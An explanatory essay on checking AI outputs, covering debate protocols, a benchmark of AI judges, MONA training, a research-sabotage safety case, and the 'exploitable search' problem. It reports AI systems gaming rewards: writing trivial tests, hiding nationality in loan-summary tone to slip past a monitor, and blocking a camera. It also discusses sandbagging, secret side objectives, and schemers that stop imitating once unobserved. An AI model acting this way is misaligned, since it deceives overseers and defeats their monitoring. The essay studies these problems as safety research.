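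The drawback is a wide gap between Δ and Δ₀. An honest prover needs extra digits of precision, and in the paper's analysis the number of digits that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers of additions and multiplications in the calculation. The ratio of Δ to Δ₀ can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers. For a calculation with many layers, the prover may have to be far more accurate than the verifier can enforce.

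### Comparing two answers

Costs, bounds and thresholds all require a number for each output, and nobody can calculate one for "a good holiday". But people can often say which of two holidays they would prefer. Irving and colleagues use such comparisons in their debate game. In their holiday example, one AI system, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the judge can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob, the other system, answers "Bali", so the judge can compare the two.

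A judge who can rank any two destinations is enough to find the best one under perfect play. If Alice names anything worse than the best, Bob names something better and wins, so Alice can win only by naming the best. The claim that Alice can win is "there is x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1", where q is the question, x is Alice's destination, y is Bob's, and H is the judge, who returns 1 if Alice wins. Ties must go to Alice for this to work. The decision problems that can be written in this form, with a judge who runs in polynomial time, make up the class Σ₂P.

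The cheapest trip was hard to certify because the claim had to hold "for all y". In the debate, Bob's answer takes the place of a certificate. The judge makes only one comparison, between Alice's answer and the strongest rival Bob can find, instead of going through all the destinations.

The comparison may need further argument. In Irving and colleagues' example, Bob's Bali sounds warmer than Alice's Alaska, so the judge favours Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. Each turn adds a "there is" or "for all" to the formula, and this pattern also fits games and sequences of moves. Alice is not allowed to answer "Bali" with "Hawaii", because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska, and the debate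 tests only whether her opening answer can withstand a challenge.

A win for Alice shows that Alaska is the best destination only if, among other conditions, Bob can find a better one when it exists. Perfect play guarantees this, but a real AI system has to search for the better destination and may miss it. For example, if Alice proposes a 94 km round trip and neither system finds the shortest one, which is 89 km, Alice wins. The risk is greatest when Alice and Bob are copies of one model, as they are when a system trains by playing against itself. Neither copy will think of a destination that the model has never considered, and if both wrongly believe that Bali is closed to tourists, Bob won't propose it.

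The judge must also rank pairs correctly, and the rankings must be consistent with one another. If a judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, there is no best destination, and Bob can always name one the judge prefers to Alice's.

Even a judge who rarely errs can reject the best answer when Bob chooses the comparison. Suppose Alice names the best destination, there are 100 worse ones, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of getting each comparison wrong. The probability that at least one worse destination would beat Alice's is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If Bob can predict the judge's mistakes, he can almost always pick a destination that wins, so Alice gains little by naming the best one. Further turns help only if Alice can use them to show the judge the mistake.

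### How well do judges compare research proposals?

In AI safety research, people would like AI systems to choose well among options that nobody can score by formula. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, measures how often AI models agree with experienced researchers when choosing between two research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. That researcher's preference counts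 as the correct answer.

To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had judged the same proposals but not taken part in that discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. This estimate is indirect because the scores for the two proposals in a pair often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. Baig and colleagues think this makes the figure slightly too low.

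Of the 19 AI models in the test, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, and all the other models were within that range, the lowest at about 41%. With little reasoning effort, Fable 5 scored 48%.

A score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck, because there are so few pairs and some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. A judge that was reliably below chance would be worse than a coin flip, because an AI system that learned to write proposals the judge picks would learn to write the ones researchers like less.

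Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A debater who knew of these biases could exploit them by choosing a rival proposal that the judge was likely to overrate.

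Commenters on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. One calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might well improve both results. Longer reasoning did improve Fable 5's score, but most of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at several effort levels showed no consistent gain.

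Agreement with researchers is also only a stand-in for quality, since nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which was more useful. Other benchmarks use different stand-ins. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conference reviewers' soundness scores for 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from submitted papers. *TastyBench* (2025) uses how quickly a paper gathers citations. Models were bad at predicting which of two papers would gather citations faster, but *TastyBench* also says that citations are probably a poor measure of a project's worth.

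The human figures may be more worrying for debate than the models' scores. The 77% applies only to pairs for which one researcher saw a clear difference. Before the discussions, researchers who scored proposals for the same question agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. Under perfect play, Bob will often answer with a close rival, and people disagree most on close pairs. A wrong verdict between two nearly equal proposals does little harm. But even when one researcher saw a clear difference, other researchers' scores ranked the two proposals in the opposite order in almost a quarter of cases.

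Among judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident, agreement with researchers from the other discussion pair rose from 59% before the discussions to 68% after them. Across all judgments, it fell from 53% to 49%. Discussing a proposal may have helped researchers recognise when they had good grounds for a view, while leaving many of their other verdicts as unreliable as before.

Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to classify why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. An opposing debater could correct both kinds of mistake by quoting the passage or naming the paper. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and these disagreements might take an experiment to settle. In 21% the researchers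 weighted or combined importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, so they could rank two proposals in opposite orders even if they understood both perfectly. Which proposal is better then depends on whose weights the judge uses, and someone has to choose those weights before a debate can find the best proposal.

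## How are plans and sequences of actions checked?

An AI agent that works on a computer usually takes an action, sees what happens and takes another, perhaps thousands of times. An overseer may want to judge a single action, such as deleting a file, and then the claim is that this action is acceptable in the present situation. A plan is a fixed list of actions, such as 40 steps for moving a company's database to a new server, and the claim is that these steps lead from the present situation to the goal. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every situation that may arise, such as "if copying fails, try twice more and then call the engineer". A claim about a policy has to cover everything that could happen.

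### Replaying a plan

A fixed plan is easy to check if the verifier knows exactly what each action does. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) describes the state of the world as a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "the backup is complete". Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. The verifier checks the first action's preconditions, updates the list and goes on to the next. If every action is possible and the goal holds at the end, the plan works, however the prover found it.

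Deciding whether any plan exists is much harder. Bylander proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

A working plan proves that a plan exists, but it may be too long to serve as an NP certificate, which has to be short. Thirty conditions allow about a billion states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Plans only get this long when actions can undo earlier changes. If actions can make conditions true but never false, every useful action makes at least one more condition true. Thirty steps are then enough whenever a plan exists, so deciding whether one exists is in NP.

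Solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle requires undoing many earlier moves. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on the left peg. The player must move the whole stack to the right peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A computer can replay them in a moment, but a person checking one move per second without a break would need about 12 days.

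AI systems can already carry out plans of this length. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small OpenAI model make all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Because the strategy was supplied, the experiment tested execution, not the ability to find a plan. For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. Without this voting, a model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

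### Finding the wrong move by halving

If people have to judge the moves, they need a way to check a plan without reading all of it. Irving and colleagues describe a debate protocol for long computations that provides one. Alice, the AI system that proposes the plan, claims that her list of 1,048,575 moves takes the tower from the left peg to the right. The judge can open the list at any line but doesn't have time to read it all. Suppose move 700,000 puts a larger disc on a smaller one, and Bob, the opposing AI system, knows this.

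1. Alice states the position after move 524,288: the largest disc is on the right peg and the other 19 are on the middle peg.
2. Bob says that the second half is wrong, because moves 524,289 to 1,048,575 do not lead legally from that position to the finished tower.
3. Alice states the position after move 786,432, halfway through the disputed stretch. Bob says that the error lies before it.
4. They continue in this way, and each round halves the disputed stretch. After 20 rounds only move 700,000 is left. The judge looks it up, compares it with the positions that Alice stated before and after it, and sees that it breaks the rules.

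Alice can't hide a false claim by lying about a midpoint. If both halves were correct, the whole plan would be correct too, so a false claim always has at least one false half that Bob can name. If the plan is sound and Alice states every position truthfully, any move Bob leads the judge to will pass. Either way, the judge sees about 20 positions and checks one move.

The protocol depends on Bob to identify which half is wrong at each step, and he may have to replay the whole plan to do so. If the judge instead chose each half by coin toss, the chance of reaching the one illegal move would be about one in a million.

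Bylander uses the same halving to show that plan existence is in PSPACE. To decide whether some plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the algorithm tries every midpoint and tests both halves in the same way. It stores at most about log N states at a time, although it may run for a very long time. In a debate, Alice names one midpoint and nobody has to try the others, so she can defend the claim that a plan exists without writing the plan out.

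Halving works only if each step has exactly one possible result. Suppose a delivery van passes 100 traffic lights, each of which is green half the time, and Alice says that all of them were green. Bob can't point to a false step, because a green light is always plausible, even though the probability of the whole journey is 1 in 2^100. One remedy is to fix the outcome of every chance event in advance, as part of the question. In 2018, Irving and colleagues doubted that real AI systems could learn to play this version, especially where small differences quickly grow large, and they left the problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed debates for computations with random steps, provided that small changes in the probabilities hardly affect the result.

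Alice, Bob and the judge must also agree on what a description of the state must include. In the Towers of Hanoi, it is enough to say which peg each disc is on. Halfway through a database move, the description would have to include the data, the passwords, the running programs and anything else that could affect a later step. If it leaves out that a backup disk is nearly full, the plan may fail even if both halves look correct. The full description may also be too long for a judge to read. Irving and colleagues would let the debaters reveal small parts of such material, but this helps only if the judge can be sure that those parts are genuine. Even a perfect check relies on a model of what each action does, and that model may be wrong.

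### Judging a policy by playing it out

A Go player needs a policy rather than a fixed list of moves, because the right move depends on what the opponent does. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Only someone about as strong as AlphaZero can directly judge a move it proposes. But a second copy can answer with the best countermove it can find, the first copy can reply, and so on until the game ends. A novice can then check that both sides followed the rules and count the score.

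The game shows only one of a vast number of possible continuations, but it is informative because each side had an incentive to steer towards the continuation that was worst for the other. The result would settle whether the original position was won if play were perfect. If play is only strong, the result is evidence, just as an amateur who watches two professionals play one game has some reason to think the winner is the better player. As in the debate about holiday destinations, both copies may overlook the same reply, so the proposed move can win the game even if it is a mistake.

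Go is also unusually convenient because its rules define the score. When a policy runs a company's servers for a year, there may be no agreed way to score the result. Real tasks also usually have no opponent. If Bob could choose everything that happens to the delivery van, he would make all 100 lights red and defeat policies that work well on almost any real day. An overseer who cares about ordinary days needs a claim about probabilities, such as "the van arrives on time in 95% of cases", and playing out one journey gives only weak evidence for such a claim.

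A short plan can be hard to check. "Repeat this action until the goal is reached" fits on one line but can run for an exponential number of steps. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that for plans with loops, deciding whether a successful plan exists is no harder than evaluating a given one. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, even when chance plays no part. A prover who supplies such a plan may therefore save the verifier very little work.

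### One debate per action

When an AI system acts in the world, each action may depend on the result of the last. For such tasks, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate about each action. During training, one system proposes the next action, a second system may object or propose a better one, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. After training, the system can act without debates if it has learned to choose actions that would win them.

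This turns a long task into many small claims of the form "this is a good next action". But some harm comes only from a combination of actions. Suppose an office agent gives a reporting program access to customer records. A week later, the agent sets up a weekly email of the program's output, and a month after that, it adds an outside consultant to the mailing list. Each action has a sensible purpose, but together they send customer records outside the company.

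A debate about the last action could reveal the leak if the judge saw the earlier actions and Bob made the connection. The connection is harder to make when thousands of actions lie in between. Sometimes no single action is clearly the wrong one, as when 500 small purchases, each reasonable, use up a year's budget. In their safety case sketch for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues say they expect debates about single actions to reduce the risk somewhat, but that catching errors that are harmful only in combination may need other methods.

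### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Training can make such combinations more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward over a whole task. If an early action makes it easier to get a high reward later, training reinforces that action, even if it works by deceiving the overseer. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the system's designers would not want.

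Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model learns from that estimate and any immediate reward, and nothing that happens later changes the reward for the action. In symbols, ordinary training values an action at step t by

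r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …,

often with smaller weights for later rewards. MONA uses only

r(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is the overseer's approval. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so simple and thorough tests both get a reward of 0.9. The program then gets 1.0 if the tests are simple and 0.6 if they are thorough, because simple tests are easier to pass. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which favours simple tests by 1.9 to 1.5. In MONA, the test-writing step gets 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests simple, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

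Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example by giving every test the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests it had not seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked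 for mentions of nationality almost never found any. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, this model's performance fell sharply. The results of the model trained with MONA hardly changed, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The last environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view and collect a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and collected the second reward in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

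These environments were built to contain a tempting reward hack, and two of them had only two steps. A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not stick to it, so there was no lasting reward hack for MONA to prevent.

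Even when MONA works, it may keep a system from learning good actions that people don't recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand, so a system trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. In Go this would only be a disadvantage, because the score can be trusted. In a task with a flawed measure of success, a baffling move that scores well may be brilliant or may just exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones.

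MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge well. The model still has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is.

Approval has to rest on whether an action seems sensible in advance, which limits the system to plans that the overseer can follow. Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's estimates for the loan applications by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and seeing how well it did. The hidden signals came back, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions.

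Heath tested MONA with approval from an imperfect learned overseer. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and to the camera trick, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run the agent never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of reward hacking is weak evidence that MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

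MONA would not necessarily have stopped the office agent's leak either. It removes the reward for discovering a harmful combination of actions whose benefit comes later. But if the overseer finds each of the three actions useful, the agent gets approval for all three, and the customer records still leave the company.

### How many bad actions are tolerable?

Since no method catches every bad action, safety also depends on how much harm the missed ones can do. Buhl and colleagues include this in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They call a setting low-stakes if a few bad decisions can cause only a little harm. In a high-stakes setting, even a few could be disastrous.

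If one action in 1,000 is bad, an agent that takes 10,000 actions will take ten bad ones on average. If the agent edits drafts and people can restore every earlier version, this may be a nuisance. If one of the ten deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, the 9,990 good actions don't make up for the loss. The overseer can tolerate this error rate only if every bad action is reversible and the ten together can't cause serious harm.

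The safety case sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and then delivers a research paper. Debates assess every action, and the agent's training continues throughout. Further debates examine the finished paper, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them. The company resets the data centre after each run so that the agent cannot build on bad actions from earlier runs.

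The next step in the argument is to compare the number of bad actions expected from the agent in one run with Z, the smallest number that would be enough for successful sabotage. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected number is ten. If errors were independent, the chance of reaching Z would be less than one in a million for a Z of 30 and above 99.99% for a Z of 1.

An agent that wanted to do harm would not make its errors at random, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible and that the errors may form a coordinated attack. A low average error rate also doesn't rule out many errors in a single run. An agent could take no bad actions in 99 runs of 10,000 actions, take 1,000 in the hundredth run and still average one in 1,000. Continued training is meant to keep the error rate from drifting like this, and the resets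 limit coordination between runs. But the agent might interfere with the resets, and copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages.

Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't yet support a strong version of this argument. For example, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has not held back during training to avoid learning certain behaviour.

The argument fails altogether in high-stakes settings, because training after a disaster comes too late. To keep the chance of any bad action among 10,000 below 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. One idea is to have the agent generate many candidate actions, debate them before it acts, and carry out only those that pass. Buhl and colleagues think this could reduce the remaining harm but would not be enough by itself to make a high-stakes setting safe.

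## What can an AI do with the choice among answers that all pass?

Suppose an AI system writes a report that passes every check, and in 20 places two wordings would have been equally good. Then 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions of the report would pass. A proof that the report is acceptable settles one bit, yes or no, but the system can still pick any of these versions because the claim is true of all of them. That choice amounts to 20 bits, the same as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. In general, if N outputs pass, the choice among them amounts to log₂ N bits. A thousand reports like this one leave 20,000 bits, about as much as a page of text.

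This freedom is usually harmless, and people who write reports have it too. But suppose a travel assistant often finds two equally good hotels, one of them from a certain chain, and always recommends the chain's. Each recommendation is sound. Over 1,000 such cases, the chain gets 1,000 bookings, whereas choosing by coin flip would have given it about 500. Counting bookings by chain would immediately reveal the pattern, but an overseer would have to think of doing it.

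### A second objective

Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*, a post about research at the UK AI Security Institute. They start with a known reward R(x, y) between 0 and 1 for output y on task x. Finding the best possible output is usually infeasible, so they compare an AI system with a baseline system whose average reward is nearly as high as possible. The AI system does its job if its average reward is within a small margin ε of the baseline's. The problem is that it may also achieve something else while meeting this standard.

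An AI might have a secret second reward S and choose, among the outputs that score well on the reward R, those that also score well on S. Or it might use its choices as an information channel, making its outputs depend on extra bits unrelated to the task. Pfau and Irving think that closing this channel would roughly solve the problem of the secret reward too, because outputs that depend on almost nothing but the task can hardly depend on which secret goal the system has.

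Training for correct answers does not settle how a model chooses among them. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) writes the usual objective as

J₀(π) = Σ π(y) r(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives output y, and r(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. If there are 1,000 correct outputs, a model that always gives the same one scores 1. So does a model that spreads its answers evenly over all 1,000, and so does one that picks among them for a purpose of its own. In practice, training on a single reward tends to narrow the range of a model's solutions, which *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes as widely documented. A narrow range is no sign of a secret goal, but it does mean that models don't choose evenly among good answers by default.

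The margin ε also gives a system some choice. Learning theory usually treats the failures within this margin as random, but UK AISI's research agenda points out that a capable system might choose where they occur.

Pfau and Irving's main example is an AI system that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is ordinary sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because advice that included the missing points would win a comparison if people could recognise those points once they saw them. The commenter thought a harder case was an output that does well on everything people can check and also serves a side objective too subtle for them to recognise even with a good explanation. The reply was that some flaws are easier for a model to produce than to explain, and that harm can build up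 over a series of outputs, as in the office agent's leak.

So far the concern is mostly about future systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. That is reassuring about sabotage that a reviewer can recognise, but biased choices among good outputs would be harder to confirm.

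### Leaving only one answer

A rule such as "the largest prime factor" removes the freedom altogether, as long as the verifier can check that the prover followed it. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, defined interactive proofs for this purpose. For every input x that has a solution, the proof system singles out one solution s(x), called canonical, and meets two conditions:

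- Some prover can get the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.

If x has no solution, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, again whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol can bring these probabilities close to 1.

In the search for a meeting, the prover could arrange for Bob to attend alone by falsely answering "no" about Ann. If the canonical outcome is the first in dictionary order, with "true" before "false", the prover would have to prove that no acceptable meeting includes Ann to get the same result. That claim is false, so the verifier would almost certainly reject it. The prover can still refuse to cooperate, but the overseer can see that it has refused.

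Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden give such a proof for graph isomorphism. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other, and the task is to find such a relabelling. Ten relabellings work for two rings of five points, because point 1 can go to any of five places and the ring can run in either direction. The canonical relabelling sends point 1 to the lowest-numbered place that works, then point 2 to the lowest-numbered place that still works, and so on.

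The prover has to show that every lower number would have failed, which means proving for each one that two networks, with some of their points marked, are not isomorphic. It can do this with a coin-toss protocol much like the one for remainders of squares. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The verifier can run all these tests at once, so the number of rounds stays constant however large the networks are.

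For other problems in NP, an interactive proof can also show that a certificate comes first in dictionary order, but the number of rounds grows with the input. The proof relies on the same translation into polynomials as Shamir's theorem, so it cannot be used when a human judge decides which solutions are acceptable.

A constant number of rounds is probably not enough for NP-complete problems, whichever solution is canonical. To show this, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden use what amounts to a tournament between inputs. For any two inputs x and y of an NP-complete problem, "at least one of x and y has a solution" is a claim in NP, so a computer can translate it into another input of the same problem. The canonical solution for that input yields a solution for x or for y, and the input it solves wins the match. An input without a solution can never beat one that has a solution.

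Among all inputs of a given length that have solutions, at least one loses half or more of its matches. We put it on a list, set aside the inputs that beat it, and repeat with the rest. Each round removes at least half of those that remain, so the list stays short, and every input with a solution beats something on it. To prove that x has no solution, it is enough to show that x loses to everything on the list.

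Every no answer would therefore have a short certificate, given a list that depends only on the input's length. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Σ₂P, the class behind the debate about holidays, is on the second level. After the collapse, alternations beyond the third level would add no power. Complexity theorists consider such a collapse unlikely.

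Easier problems allow proofs that take much less computation. In *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020) look for problems where the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier works faster than any known method of finding a solution. Linear programming is one. Suppose the bakery still earns 300 euros on a batch of bread but only breaks even on cake. Every plan with three batches of bread and up to one batch of cake then earns 900 euros. Among the most profitable plans, the canonical one has the most bread and, if several tie, the most cake, which here means three batches of bread and one of cake. To prove that this plan is canonical, the prover adds a profit on cake so small that it can only break ties, then gives the usual duality certificate for the altered problem. With at most d variables and constraints, the verifier needs about d² steps.

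Goemans and colleagues also describe a case where freedom to choose is a security risk. A central authority picks the public parameters of an encryption system that everyone will use. Many choices are valid, but the authority might pick one for which it knows a secret way to break the encryption. If it can prove that its parameters are canonical, users know that it had no choice.

This remedy is hard to apply to contracts and research plans. In principle, a debate could enforce dictionary order by having Alice offer a contract and letting Bob win if he names an acceptable one that comes earlier. But Alice would have to find the earliest acceptable contract, which may be far harder than writing a good one, and that contract would probably be a strange document that barely passes. Asking for the best contract makes more sense, but then somebody has to prove that no other contract is better.

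### Choosing at random

An AI system that picked evenly at random among the good outputs could not favour a side objective. Entropy measures how unpredictable the system's choice is. For the report with a million versions, entropy is about 20 bits if every version is equally likely and 0 if the system always delivers the same one. A training method can add a bonus for entropy, or it can aim to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, as a family of methods called GFlowNets does.

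Pfau and Irving say that training would largely solve the problem if it reached the ideal result, but they expect that to be infeasible in most cases. A model that falls short of the ideal can raise its entropy on choices that don't matter. Suppose that 19 of a program's 20 free choices are variable names and one affects security. A model that randomises the names but always makes the security choice the same way has 19 of the 20 possible bits of entropy, and it still controls the choice that affects security.

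Something similar happened by accident in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), where researchers rewarded a model for variety and for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look diverse. When the researchers counted variety only to the extent that a response was related to the question, the model added superficially related text instead. It stopped adding such text when a reward model judged the whole response. This works for padding because a judge can recognise it, but randomness is needed for important choices that a judge can't recognise.

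Theoretical computer science has another way to force randomness. The overseer picks a random hash function, which scrambles any text into k bits, and accepts only outputs whose hash is all zeros. With k = 20, only about one output in a million qualifies, so the system needs about a million attempts to find one, and almost none of the report's 20 free choices remain. But a long program may have thousands of harmless choices in its layout, comments and names. With k = 20, a program with 1,000 free bits would still have 980. With k = 1,000, the search would take about 10^301 attempts, and Pfau and Irving know of no efficient way to do it.

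In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the institute's work, Pfau describes a more modest aim than making a truly random choice among good outputs. The choice would only have to look random under a limited class of tests, chosen to cover the differences that matter.

### A game that rewards variety

Pfau and Irving propose to train for this with a game between two AI systems:

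1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, a test that marks some of the possible outputs.
2. Alice, who doesn't know the classifier, produces an output.
3. If the classifier does not mark her output, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an unmarked output that scores about as well.

Suppose there are four equally good hotels and Alice always recommends the first. Bob marks that one, names another and wins. His best strategy is to mark all but one of the four, so Alice wins only if she names the one he left out. If she favours any hotel, Bob leaves out one she names less often. Her best strategy is to choose each hotel with equal probability, which wins a quarter of the time. Bob doesn't need to know whether Alice has a secret goal, or what it is.

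Choosing evenly among the high-scoring outputs is safe only if enough of them are good. Pfau and Irving therefore make a "symmetric solutions assumption", that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible reward. This would hold if every bad program were a good program with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without lowering the score much. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs would be good, but this also requires each bad output to have a different good partner. If one good program could be spoiled in ten ways without changing its score much, an even choice among the eleven versions would be bad ten times out of eleven.

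With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same result as an ideal entropy bonus. The game's possible advantage is that designers can restrict Bob's classifiers. Pfau and Irving suggest defining each classifier by a short prompt to a language model, and marking an output if the model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing by randomising names. The method then depends on whether short prompts can identify every dangerous kind of output. Bob could also undermine it if he shared Alice's goals and deliberately played badly to help her.

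Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the game may reward bad behaviour. Suppose the only classifiers are "has a flaw" and "has no flaw". If Alice always writes flawless programs, Bob can choose "has no flaw", which picks out her program, and win by offering a flawed program that scores as well. Alice can protect herself only by including a flaw half the time, even if she would never have done so otherwise. Greenblatt saw no way to reduce the bad behaviour from half the time to almost never.

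The reply was that nearly all outputs would be good in the ideal solution, so an Alice who is always good would already be close to it. Greenblatt answered that this brings back the ideal, evenly spread solution that the restricted classifiers were meant to replace. The defence then shifted to the range of classifiers, most of which would have nothing to do with safety, such as "draws on a certain earlier paper". Bob would mostly use those against a harmless Alice. An Alice with a secret goal would struggle to serve it in task after task, because Bob would learn to choose classifiers that her outputs fail.

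This is a weaker claim than the original. The game might keep Alice from always suggesting the same kind of experiment, and from planting flaws that all serve one purpose. Making flaws rare would require a very strong assumption about the classifiers, and the reply concedes that this assumption probably fails for flaws in code. Spreading the flaws across many purposes could prevent sabotage that requires many outputs working together, but not sabotage that requires only one output.

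### Staying close to what people would write

Greenblatt prefers to keep the system close to human behaviour. A second model learns to imitate how people would continue a piece of work, and training penalises the system for departing from that model's probabilities, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If people would choose evenly among the million versions of the report, a system that always delivers one particular version has a divergence of about 20 bits. Elaborate schemes need many unusual choices, so they incur a large penalty. A preference for one of two equally popular hotels adds at most one bit, so it is penalised very little.

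The imitator has to be trustworthy too. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains how ordinary imitation can fail on long answers. A model that secretly had other aims could imitate people faithfully during training. Later, halfway through writing an answer, it might notice that it had made a mistake no person would have made, infer that nobody would train it on this answer, and stop imitating.

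The suggested remedy is to have people continue answers that the AI has begun, in passages of perhaps 200 words, and to train on those continuations. A beginning written by an AI would no longer show the model that training is over. If there are a billion tasks and people work on 1% of them, the model would, by the write-up's conjecture, fail on purpose at most about once in ten million tasks. This assumes that training works as intended and that the model can't tell training tasks from the rest.

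In their reply, Pfau and Irving welcomed a penalty of this kind as an addition. But the penalty needs a continuing supply of human work, and it holds a system back once the system is better than the people it imitates, which is the situation that most concerns Pfau and Irving.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) also raise a theoretical objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. An imitator can't be sure what people would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. A system trained by reinforcement learning can exploit this uncertainty to behave unlike the people while staying close to the imitator, at a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues prefer an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

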